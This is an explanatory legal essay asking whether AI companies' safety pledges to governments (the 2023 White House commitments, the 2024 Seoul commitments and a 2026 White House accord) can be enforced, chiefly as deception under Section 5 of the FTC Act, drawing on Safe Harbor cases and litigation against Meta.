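# Are AI Safety Pledges Made to Governments Legally Binding?

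## What have AI companies promised to governments, and in what words?

AI safety pledges are public promises that artificial intelligence (AI) companies make to governments about how they will test, secure and report on their systems. Leading developers have made three sets since 2023. Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, and others joined later. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, at an international summit in South Korea. In September 2026, the heads of six companies and the US president signed a third document at the White House (the 2026 accord). No legislature passed any of the three. The word "voluntary" appears in the text of the first two, and the press uses it to describe the third.

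A voluntary pledge can still be legally binding, since people enter every contract voluntarily and courts enforce contracts. A lawyer would first ask which of three main kinds of statement the pledge is. A *representation* conveys a fact or an intention on which its audience may rely, such as "outside experts test our models before release". An *enforceable promise* is a commitment for which a court will give a remedy if the company breaks it, usually because it is part of a contract. A *political statement* declares policy or goodwill. A company that abandons one may damage its reputation, but nobody has a legal remedy. The categories overlap somewhat, since a company that promises to publish test results also represents that it intends to publish them. They also apply to individual statements, so one document can contain all three.

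The main American statute on representations is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, so a company can violate the statute without breaking any contract.

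### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it had secured commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American National Standards Institute titled its report *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), but the White House text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has no signatures and names no companies. It is a list of commitments under a short preface. Readers can link a company to a particular clause only through the administration's announcement or the company's own statements. OpenAI made such a statement in *Moving AI governance forward*, which reprinted the list on its website and credited the White House as the original publisher.

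The list has eight heads, in three groups called safety, security and trust. The companies commit to:

1. "red-team" their models, which means having testers inside and outside the company attack a system to find dangerous behaviour, in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security;
2. work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
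3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against hackers and insiders;
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
5. develop and deploy means, such as watermarks, by which users can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate;
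7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The verbs vary a good deal in strength, and the text under a heading is sometimes firmer than the heading itself. In the second heading, companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information, but in the text below it they commit to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Under the sixth, they commit to publishing a report on every "significant" new model that they release to the public and that falls within scope. Each report is to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing, with an exception for dangerous capabilities that a company could not responsibly disclose. The language under the seventh heading gets weaker toward the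 end, where companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams.

None of the eight commitments makes a model's release depend on its test results. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published at the time by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, lists principles for release decisions among the notable omissions. A company could red-team a model, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway, and still have kept its word on all three points. In the preface, the White House wrote that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before the public gets them. But that is the government's description of what companies owe, and it isn't among the commitments the companies made.

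The preface also helps clarify the word "voluntary", which could mean only that the companies were free to join, as with any contract, or that they remain free to leave. The second reading is more natural, because the White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and went on to call for new laws and enforcement. It probably would not have written this if it believed the commitments were already binding.

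The July scope clause covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out within days that this leaves out every system no more capable than GPT-4. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, almost every flagship model of later years is covered. If it means the frontier at the time a model is released, only a model more powerful than all existing ones is covered, and a company whose best model ranks second does not have to report on it.

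The administration reworded the clause when it recruited a second group. On 12 September 2023 the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability had joined, and described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Most of these companies were not at the frontier, so the July clause would have required almost nothing of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, therefore compares each new model with its own developer's most advanced model. If Cohere releases its best model yet and the model still trails GPT-4, only the September wording covers it.

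The September text has a wider scope but softer duties. It recognises that "different AI actors have different responsibilities". It makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law, regulations and the company's existing contracts, and it limits attention to particular dangers, such as biological weapons, to cases where they are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. The document does not state whether these changes also apply to the first seven companies. Apple became the sixteenth participant in July 2024, when the White House announced that the company had "signed onto" the commitments.

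One sentence deals with how long all this lasts, and it is the same in both versions. The companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until there are regulations on "substantially the same issues". A drafter who wanted a fixed term would have written "will remain". "Intend" describes a state of mind in 2023. If a company sincerely meant to carry on and later changed its plans, the sentence was true when the company adopted it, and an opponent would need evidence that the company never had the intention at all. (Whether later statutes have met the end condition is a separate matter.)

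### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second set came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted in May 2024. On 21 May the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list was much more international than the American one. Nine were from the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's online edition, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained more names on 7 February 2025. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, these were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which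 brings the total to 20.

The commitments again appear in a government publication, but this time it names the companies. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, opens with an announcement by the two governments that the listed organisations "have agreed" to what follows, and later refers to the same organisations as "undersigned". It seems unclear what kind of document this is. The British government files it under "Guidance", while AGORA classes it as a private-sector proposal that is "not yet enacted".

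The organisations "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly and to show how they have done so "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. English lawyers often use "undertaking" for a binding promise, such as one that a party gives to a court. But the same sentence of the pledge refers to "voluntary commitments", so the word "undertake" is not enough to show that the pledge is binding. The promise to publish a framework does specify a document and a deadline, and outsiders have checked whether signatories kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated tally by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists frameworks from twelve of the signatories and names six that had not yet published one.

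What a framework must contain is the most demanding part of any of the three texts. It works in steps:

- The company sets thresholds at which the severe risks of a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and give specific examples.
- It assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, or how close the model is to doing so.
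- It explains how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep the risk within the threshold.
- If no mitigation can do that, the company must stop. In that extreme case organisations "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This is the rule on release decisions that GovAI had found missing from the 2023 list. Its weakness is that the company itself sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether the mitigation is good enough. A definition at the end of the text, under which it should be "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", slightly limits this discretion. If a company publishes a precise threshold, others can check its conduct against the promise, but a vague threshold leaves the promise vague.

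The document also says that, because the science is still developing, the organisations' "approaches" to meeting its three outcomes "may evolve", provided that they publish updates with their reasons. The outcomes are broad aims, such as managing risks effectively. The approaches are those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise to stop in paragraph IV. On a literal reading, a company could therefore give up even that promise without breach, as long as it publicly explained why. A stricter reader would answer that nobody can manage severe risks effectively while ignoring thresholds, so the outcome itself still requires companies to keep the promise. The wording better supports the literal reading, under which the clearest breach would be to loosen a framework without publishing the change and the reasons for it.

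The signatories also affirm a list of "current best practices", which covers the same eight topics as the White House commitments, in the same order. So companies such as Mistral, Naver and Zhipu, which never dealt with the White House, accepted roughly the same list. The scope is a little wider than in July 2023, because "frontier AI" here includes general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones, not only those that surpass them.

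### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump met technology executives at the White House and afterwards posted a one-page text on Truth Social. It is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

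Unlike the earlier texts, this one is signed. The signatories are Trump, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Reports disagree about which company Musk signed for. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) says SpaceX, while Martinez's *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (2026) says "SpaceXAI". The transcription of the document in Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026) has "XAI" under his name, as does The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so the sixth company is xAI. The confusion is understandable because SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI in February 2026 and the business now goes by SpaceXAI. The signature block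 was also carelessly drafted. Martinez reports that it calls Trump "President of the Unites States". The "XAI" label alone therefore doesn't establish exactly which corporate entity Musk meant to commit.

Several large companies did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have joined all three sets of pledges.

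The accord consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and keep it from breaking into computer systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the arrangement and receives the reports.

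Some coverage made this sound compulsory. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reported that the document "mandates" the four layers. Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord's signatories "believe" each company "should" implement them. Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. By law, those agreements must be verifiable and enforceable. He says a government lawyer would immediately strike both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. He finds "will" only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

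Martin is right about those words, but he does not discuss a firmer sentence. The signatories repeat their belief that the controls and audits are critical, then add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is a present-tense statement about the companies themselves, and it could be false. If a signatory had no plan in September 2026 to hire an outside auditor, the sentence would be hard to defend as true.

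The signatories' only statement about future law is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They add that they regard the steps as critical whether or not anyone requires them, which implies that nobody required them when the companies signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcement. Trump's signature does not obviously commit the government to anything either, since the companies are to carry out all four layers and the meetings. Martin thinks the signature could plausibly signal that antitrust enforcers would tolerate the meetings, but he calls this unclear.

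### Which of these clauses could anyone test?

Under any legal theory, a claimant or regulator will have to show that a company did not do what it said, or never meant to. That is fairly easy for some clauses and nearly impossible for others. The table lists the clauses from most to least testable.

| Clause | Pledge | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the summit in France | Seoul commitments | Whether a framework was public by February 2025 |
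| "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | White House commitments | Whether each release has a report; the company can still dispute "significant" and the scope |
| Designate an independent board committee | 2026 accord | Whether the committee exists; there is no deadline and no test of independence |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | Seoul commitments | The company's test results against its own thresholds, if it publishes both |
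| "implement robust internal controls" | 2026 accord | Very little, since "robust" has no agreed measure |
| "Prioritize research on societal risks" | White House commitments | Almost nothing, since there is no budget or baseline to compare |

The accord is vaguer than its subject matter would suggest, because companies routinely set up audits and board committees, and lawyers know how to define them. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky complains that the signatories left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposed no way to measure them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the external audits have no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both truthfully report an independent assessment and mean different things by it.

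A clause can be testable without being legally enforceable. Anyone could check online whether a company had published its Seoul framework on time, but a court would still ask to whom the company owed the framework and what it received in return. The White House text of July 2023 mixes different kinds of statement. The sentence about what companies "intend" is a representation about their plans. The clause on publishing reports is worded as a promise, and it is the most likely of the eight to interest a court if the other conditions for enforcement are met. The pledge to help with society's greatest challenges, from climate change to early cancer detection, is a political statement, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had broken it.

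## Can a promise made to a government deceive consumers?

To bring a deception case under Section 5, the FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers, but AI companies made their pledges to presidents and ministers. A pledge can be deceptive only if it also counts as a statement to consumers, which depends on who repeated it, where, and in what words.

### What counts as deception

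The FTC explained its test for deception in the *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to a congressional committee from which two commissioners dissented. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does about a product. The FTC does not have to show that the statement fooled anyone or was intended to deceive. The test is still in use. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to apply it to AI developers that market their models as giving the best available answer.

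The first element covers promises as well as descriptions. The FTC lists "failure to perform promised services" as a deceptive practice, and one of its examples is Jay Norris, a seller that guaranteed "immediate and prompt" delivery and did not consistently provide it. A company that makes an objective claim in an advertisement implies that it has some basis for the claim. If a developer advertised that its safeguards stop its models from breaking into computer systems, the FTC could ask what tests the developer had run when it made the claim, and the claim could be deceptive even if nobody yet knew whether it was true.

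A false statement to an official is as much a representation as one to a shopper, but the audience affects who was likely to be misled. Nearly all the FTC's examples involve a seller talking to a buyer, through an advertisement, a label, a warranty or a salesperson at the door. Buyers hear about a pledge to a government second-hand, so the FTC would have to argue that the company was addressing them too. The wording of the pledges gives that argument some support. The 2026 accord, as The Western Journal quotes it, opens with companies' responsibility to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The watermark clause in the White House commitments is expressly for the benefit of users.

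Under the reasonable-consumer element, the FTC judges a statement aimed at a particular group by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. It would assess a drug advertisement for doctors, for instance, in light of what doctors know. A company could argue in its defence that it addressed its pledge to White House staff, who understood politics and knew how little "work toward" commits anyone to. But the comparison with doctors is weak, because officials don't choose chatbots for the public the way doctors choose drugs for patients. The White House also announced the pledges at a public event so that other people would hear about them.

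If ordinary readers are the right audience, the FTC does not need to show that most of them misunderstood. A statement can have several reasonable meanings, and the company is liable if one of them is false and misleads a significant minority. The company is not liable for foolish readings, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A reader could reasonably conclude from the White House commitments that outsiders test new frontier models, but concluding that the White House has certified those models as safe goes well beyond the text. A company that advertised its models as "White House approved" would, however, encourage that mistake.

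The FTC generally doesn't act against obvious exaggeration or opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. It can act against an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents the basis for it, or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact. It also generally treats an expert's opinion as a representation of fact. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Martin criticised the 2026 accord's use of "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove these words false. That is a good reason to keep them out of a contract, but statements that use them can still be deceptive. If internal messages showed that a signatory's leaders thought outside audits were useless, "we believe" would be a false statement about what they believed. Such evidence would be hard to get without a subpoena, which the FTC can issue.

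The third element is materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. It justifies the presumption for express claims with the Supreme Court's remark that a business that chooses to promote something presumably thinks consumers are interested, "in the absence of factors that would distort the decision to advertise". An invitation from the president looks like such a factor, because a company that pledges outside testing at the White House's request has not shown that it thinks buyers care about such testing. The presumption makes more sense if the company later repeats the claim on its own sales page.

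### The lawyers' case for enforcement

Advocacy groups and some members of Congress welcomed the July 2023 announcement as a first step but wanted enforceable guardrails. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could already enforce the commitments because of what the companies had done in public. Senior people from all seven companies stood at the White House and affirmed principles that the government had posted online. At least some of the companies then repeated the commitments on their own websites. OpenAI posted the list, Microsoft added commitments of its own on testing and cybersecurity, and Google described programmes it already had.

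Kelley Drye adds that the FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, and even if the company promised only to follow voluntary principles. The firm says the FTC judges such statements by their "net impression" on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting does not necessarily protect the company. It concedes that many of the principles are vague or concern the future, but it considers at least two of them "actionable now": the commitments to internal and external testing and to public reporting on what systems can and cannot do. It says the states have virtually identical powers under their own consumer-protection laws.

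Other law firms reached the same conclusion that summer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* observes that the announcement contained no enforcement terms, and that the companies exposed themselves to Section 5 by making the commitments public. A note on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, warns ordinary businesses that the FTC could enforce an AI framework they adopted voluntarily, and mentions that Amazon publicly touted its commitment to responsible AI after the pledge. A claim about who tested a model would be a much better example of something the FTC could police, because "responsible" is close to a boast that nobody takes literally.

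Kelley Drye's argument is weakest where it applies the rules on "promises to consumers" to a promise made beside the president. Those rules fit only if the public was also an intended audience. Later FTC guidance for companies that host AI models does not fully resolve this problem. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, these companies must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". Crowell & Moring's *Need a Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance* concludes that commitments need not be in the terms of service that a user accepts. But the guidance still assumes that the company was speaking to its customers.

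The point about net impression is more convincing, and Davis Wright Tremaine's wording supports it. In the White House text, the companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until regulation arrives, but the firm told its readers that they "will remain in effect" until then. If lawyers writing for clients dropped the word "intend", the public would probably miss it too, and the FTC could argue that the net impression was a promise to continue. The FTC has long held that accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline.

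A consumer who reads that a company has voluntarily committed to outside testing will expect outside testing. A company would argue that the word "voluntary" means nobody should rely on the pledges, but it means only that the law didn't require them. Some clauses are still too vague to deceive anyone, even when judged by their net impression. A pledge to "prioritize" research, for example, creates no definite belief that the company's later conduct could contradict.

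Kelley Drye admits that most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements. The FTC has challenged statements in hundreds of privacy policies, but when a company settles, no judge decides whether the FTC read the law correctly. The settlements therefore show what the agency is willing to charge, and that companies often find it cheaper to agree than to fight. They are weaker evidence of what a court would hold, particularly on a pledge to a government. The firm is well placed to predict the agency's behaviour because it recruited two former senior FTC officials, one of whom had headed the agency's consumer-protection bureau (*Jessica Rich and Laura Riposo VanDruff, Two Former Senior FTC Officials*). But it also has some reason to stress the risk, because it earns money by advising companies on how to avoid the FTC.

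### The closest precedent: Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The precedent that Kelley Drye relies on most concerns data about Europeans. European law restricts the export of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, and the United States has no general privacy statute that would qualify. From 2000, American companies could still receive the data through a scheme called Safe Harbor if they certified to the US Department of Commerce each year, and declared publicly, that they followed a set of privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck the scheme down in 2015. A similar successor, Privacy Shield, began in 2016, and the court struck it down in 2020.

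Both schemes were much like the AI pledges in that joining was voluntary and a company that joined made its formal promise to a government department. The FTC nevertheless brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. In June 2014 it approved final orders against 14 of them, including the file-sharing company BitTorrent and three American football teams. The FTC charged that the companies had told website visitors they were certified under Safe Harbor when they had let their certifications lapse.

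An earlier case concerned the substance of the Safe Harbor principles. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, because it had used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network, Buzz, without giving users the required notice and choice. Google settled and accepted a 20-year order that forbade it to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. A first deception under Section 5 normally leads to an order and no fine, but a company that violates the order can face heavy penalties. A voluntary promise can therefore become a binding duty, but only for the company that signed the settlement.

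The analogy has two main gaps. Safe Harbor required companies to make a public declaration, usually in their own privacy policies, and the FTC treated that declaration as deceptive. It did not have to argue that a certificate filed with the Department of Commerce had misled the public. None of the three AI pledges requires a company to repeat its promise to customers, so the precedent fits OpenAI, which reprinted the White House list, much better than a company that only sent an executive to the ceremony.

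The other gap is that the schemes named the FTC as an enforcer in advance, so a company that joined knew who would police its claims. The AI pledges name no enforcer. This probably matters less than it seems, because the FTC's power over false claims comes from Section 5, not from the schemes. Kelley Drye cites two supporting cases in which the FTC objected to a company's statement that it followed self-regulatory principles for advertising. One was the Safari case, where Google had claimed to belong to a trade group with its own code. The other was a 2023 case against GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on prescription drugs. Private bodies had written those codes, and no governments had negotiated over them. The firm's remaining example, a safe harbour for children's online privacy, is less useful because it exists under a statute and the FTC administers it.

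A broken pledge to test a model thoroughly would also be harder to prove than a football team's failure to renew its certificate, which is a matter of record. The FTC would first have to establish what an ordinary reader thought the pledge meant, and deciding whether the developer's testing met it could take months of expert argument.

### "Not a party" to the agreement

Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, objected to the whole idea. A month after the White House event, they predicted that a sceptical judge would wonder how the FTC could enforce a voluntary agreement to which it "is not a party", especially when Congress had given it no authority over the agreement's content. They asked whether companies that had not signed would also be liable, and they doubted that the agreement was voluntary.

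The FTC would need a role in the original promise to sue for breach of contract, but not to bring a deception case, which alleges that the company told the public something untrue. The same is true of cases over the privacy policies that companies write for their users. The law also doesn't have to require what the company promised. No statute told the Denver Broncos to join Safe Harbor, but the FTC objected when they said they had a current certificate when they did not. This reasoning does not apply to companies that made no statement, since they told the public nothing false.

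But Furchtgott-Roth and Arner are right that this is a strange way to regulate AI, because the remedy may not make a company keep its promise. A court that enforces a contract makes the company perform or pay for not performing. Deception law in its basic form only requires the company's words and conduct to match, so the company can comply by changing either. A developer accused of skipping its promised outside tests could start testing or announce clearly that it no longer promises to. The FTC often asks for more in settlements (Google's order required a privacy programme with regular outside assessments), but a company has to agree to those terms or lose in litigation first.

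Lawsuits over testimony to Congress also bear on this objection, because there too a company was addressing officials while the public listened. A group of state attorneys general has accused Meta of misleading consumers about how addictive its products are. Courthouse News reports that much of a three-hour hearing concerned how far the states could rely on statements by Meta and its executives, including some made at congressional hearings. The California Attorney General announced that the court had largely refused to dismiss the case in 2024 and had denied Meta summary judgment in June 2026, with a trial set for that August. The case also includes several other claims, one of them under a children's privacy law, so these rulings do not establish that testimony to Congress can deceive consumers, though the case does show that experienced government lawyers think the argument is worth making.

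Muslim Advocates (2021), a civil rights organisation, made a similar argument as a private plaintiff in an earlier case against Facebook. Its brief argued that a jury could find that the defendants had meant people to rely on their testimony to Congress and on private communications with the group. This was only one side's argument, made while Facebook was asking the court to dismiss the case. Still, it is a useful model for AI pledges because the plaintiff was an outsider who had listened to the testimony and did not claim that Facebook owed Congress anything under an agreement.

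The 2026 accord has revived the argument. In October 2026 Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that public commitments could let agencies such as the FTC "step in and punish the labs" that break them. He credits the idea only to "some", but Kelley Drye and Davis Wright Tremaine made the same argument about the White House commitments three years earlier. Londoño goes further and describes the government as having "carved out a method to secure enforcement". The accord doesn't support that. Even without an accord, any company that makes false public claims about its products risks a deception case.

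Londoño also complains that the accord leaves the government's powers undefined. He asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the penalty might be a ban from the market. If the FTC can act only against deception, some of these questions have at least partial answers. "Robust" would mean whatever a reasonable consumer took it to mean, which could make the clause very hard to enforce. A favourable audit would help a company show that it had grounds for its claims, but would not give it immunity, particularly if the company knew of failures that the auditor had missed. Section 5 gives the FTC no control over exports, so the kind of ban Londoño worries about would need another legal basis.

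### One promise in four places

The effect of publication is easiest to see by comparing the same promise made in different places. Suppose a developer promises to have outside experts test each new flagship model before release, then releases one that nobody outside the company has tested.

If an executive made the promise to officials in a closed meeting, no consumer heard it, so it could not have misled one. The FTC would have no deception case. The officials may have grounds for complaint under other laws.

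If the government publishes the promise on its own website, consumers can read it, but the FTC would have to connect the statement to the developer, because the government chose the words and posted them. That would be fairly easy if the developer had approved the text and sent its chief executive to the announcement. It would be harder if the text named no companies, like the White House list of July 2023, and easier if it named them all, like the Seoul commitments. Consumers might also take a promise more seriously because a government had published it, assuming that officials would check, and that would make the statement more misleading.

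If the developer puts the promise on its own website, it cannot deny that it made the statement or that it was speaking to the public. Republishing a promise can also make its wording firmer. After the 2026 accord, according to The Western Journal, Mark Zuckerberg posted that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" controls and several layers of audits, and that this "should give people more confidence" in the technology. He left out the accord's word "believe" and offered the commitment as reassurance to the general public. He was writing about the whole industry from his personal account, but that industry includes Meta, which he runs. A company might still argue that a post about public policy is not commercial speech, and the FTC would have to overcome that argument separately.

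Finally, the developer might repeat the claim in product documents, for example by stating on the new model's sales page or in its technical documentation that outside experts tested it before release. This is a false statement about a past event rather than a promise. It concerns a particular product, and buyers see it while deciding whether to use that product. The FTC evidently looks at such material, since its autumn 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic cover some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

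If the lawyers are right that the FTC can police these commitments, it is largely because companies repeated them to consumers. The original pledge then hardly matters, since the FTC could bring the same case against a developer that had never spoken to an official. The pledge might still be useful as evidence of what "tested" meant if the product page was vague and the pledge was detailed.

### Insincere promises and abandoned ones

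The legal position also depends on what the developer intended when it made the promise, because a promise implies that the speaker means to keep it. If the developer had already decided against outside testing, its promise was false when made, and the FTC could act before the developer released an untested model.

Deception of this kind can be hard to prove. Section 5 does not require the FTC to show that a company meant to deceive anyone, but when a statement is about a plan, the FTC has to find out what the plan was. Useful evidence would include budgets with no money for testing, or messages in which managers treated the pledge as public relations. *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) argues that companies will generate extensive records as they carry out the promised tests and reporting, and that the FTC could use these records as evidence.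 This is true of a company that does the tests and then misdescribes the results. A company that never meant to test anything will have fewer records, although an investigator can also learn something from their absence.

State law may set a different standard. In the Meta case, Courthouse News reports, the company's lawyer argued that executives could not have knowingly made false statements about social media addiction because it was not a recognised medical condition at the time. A lawyer for California disputed how far state laws require a company to know that its statement is false. An AI developer could use Meta's argument to defend statements about "alignment", which has no agreed definition.

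A deception case is harder to build when a company made its promise sincerely and later changed its mind. The statement was true at the time, and businesses are generally free to change their plans, so the FTC would have to look at what the company did afterward. If the company left the old promise on its website, new visitors would read something that was no longer true. The 14 companies in the 2014 orders had made this mistake. Many had presumably held valid certificates once, but they kept claiming to be certified after the certificates lapsed.

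A company could also take the promise down without telling anyone, which would be an omission. The FTC does not regard every omission as deceptive, but it can act if the company's earlier statements left customers with a reasonable belief that the company needed to correct. The case would be strongest for customers who had already paid. If a hospital bought a year's access to a model after the developer told it that outsiders would test each update, and the developer stopped the tests partway through the year, the case would resemble those about guarantees that sellers failed to honour.

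A developer that wants to drop a pledge safely should therefore say so clearly before its next sale. The announcement may need to be about as prominent as the promise was. Under the FTC's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, as Mondaq describes it, a smaller, later disclosure does not cure a prominent misrepresentation. By that standard, a company that made its pledge beside the president might not be able to withdraw it in a footnote to a technical report. The British government's page, which the company does not control, could also go on listing it under the Seoul commitments long after it had publicly abandoned them, and a consumer might believe the listing. The FTC would struggle to blame the company for that unless the company's own website still linked to the page.

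## Is a pledge to a government made "in commerce"?

Section 5 covers only acts or practices "in or affecting commerce". Whether a company's conduct meets that requirement depends on where it does business and whom the conduct affects, so the requirement is rarely a problem for a company that sells AI nationally. A company accused of deceiving people with a pledge might argue that a White House ceremony is politics, but this confuses the statute's reach with whether the company made the pledge to promote a sale. Some statutes, and to some extent the First Amendment, also require a connection with selling, which a pledge to a government may not have.

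### The reach of Section 5

The FTC Act defines "commerce" by geography, as trade among the states, with foreign nations, or within the District of Columbia or a US territory. Advertising is not part of the definition.

Section 5 originally covered only practices "in commerce", and the U.S. Supreme Court read those words narrowly in *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941). Bunte Brothers made candy in Illinois and sold some of it there in "break and take" packages, in which the amount a buyer got depended on chance. The FTC had forbidden about 120 of Bunte's competitors to sell such packages across state lines, so candy makers elsewhere could not use them to win customers in Illinois. The FTC argued that Bunte's local sales therefore handicapped interstate trade.

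The Court held that the Act did not cover the sales because they took place wholly within Illinois. Justice Frankfurter, for the majority, refused to read "in commerce" to mean "in any way affecting interstate commerce". He pointed out that the FTC had asked Congress in 1935 for power over transactions "affecting" commerce and had not received it, and he worried about giving a federal agency control over "myriads of local businesses". Justice Douglas, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that unfair competition involves the victims as well as the offender, and that some of the victims here were interstate sellers.

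Lower courts followed the majority. In *Holland Furnace Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1959), the Seventh Circuit said the Act's reach was "controlled and limited" by the phrase "in commerce". But Frankfurter had said that the case was about what Congress had done, not what it could do. In 1975 Congress added the word "affecting", which the FTC had wanted 40 years earlier, and the U.S. Code now forbids deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce".

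Section 5 would probably have covered a national AI company even under the 1941 reading. Bunte won because its candy never left Illinois. A San Francisco developer that sells subscriptions to people in Ohio is trading across state lines, and so is one that misleads those customers about its safety tests. The 1975 wording matters more for small firms. If a company sold a chatbot only to schools in Illinois, in competition with national developers, its false claims could now fall under Section 5 because they affect interstate rivals. A company also could not dismiss the White House ceremony as a local event, because the definition of commerce includes trade within the District of Columbia.

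### Pledges made abroad

The Seoul commitments raise a further problem, because companies made them at a summit in South Korea and two foreign governments announced them. The SAFE WEB Act of 2006 sets the test for such cases. Under the U.S. Code (2018), Section 5 covers deceptive practices in foreign commerce if they cause, or are likely to cause, "reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States", or if they "involve material conduct occurring within the United States". The test is stricter for unfair methods of competition in foreign trade, which must have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on certain kinds of American commerce, so the FTC can pursue deception abroad more easily.

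The nine American companies on the original Seoul list would find it hard to avoid the test. If one of them wrote a misleading account of its safety framework at its California headquarters, that would very likely count as material conduct in the United States, even if most readers were British.

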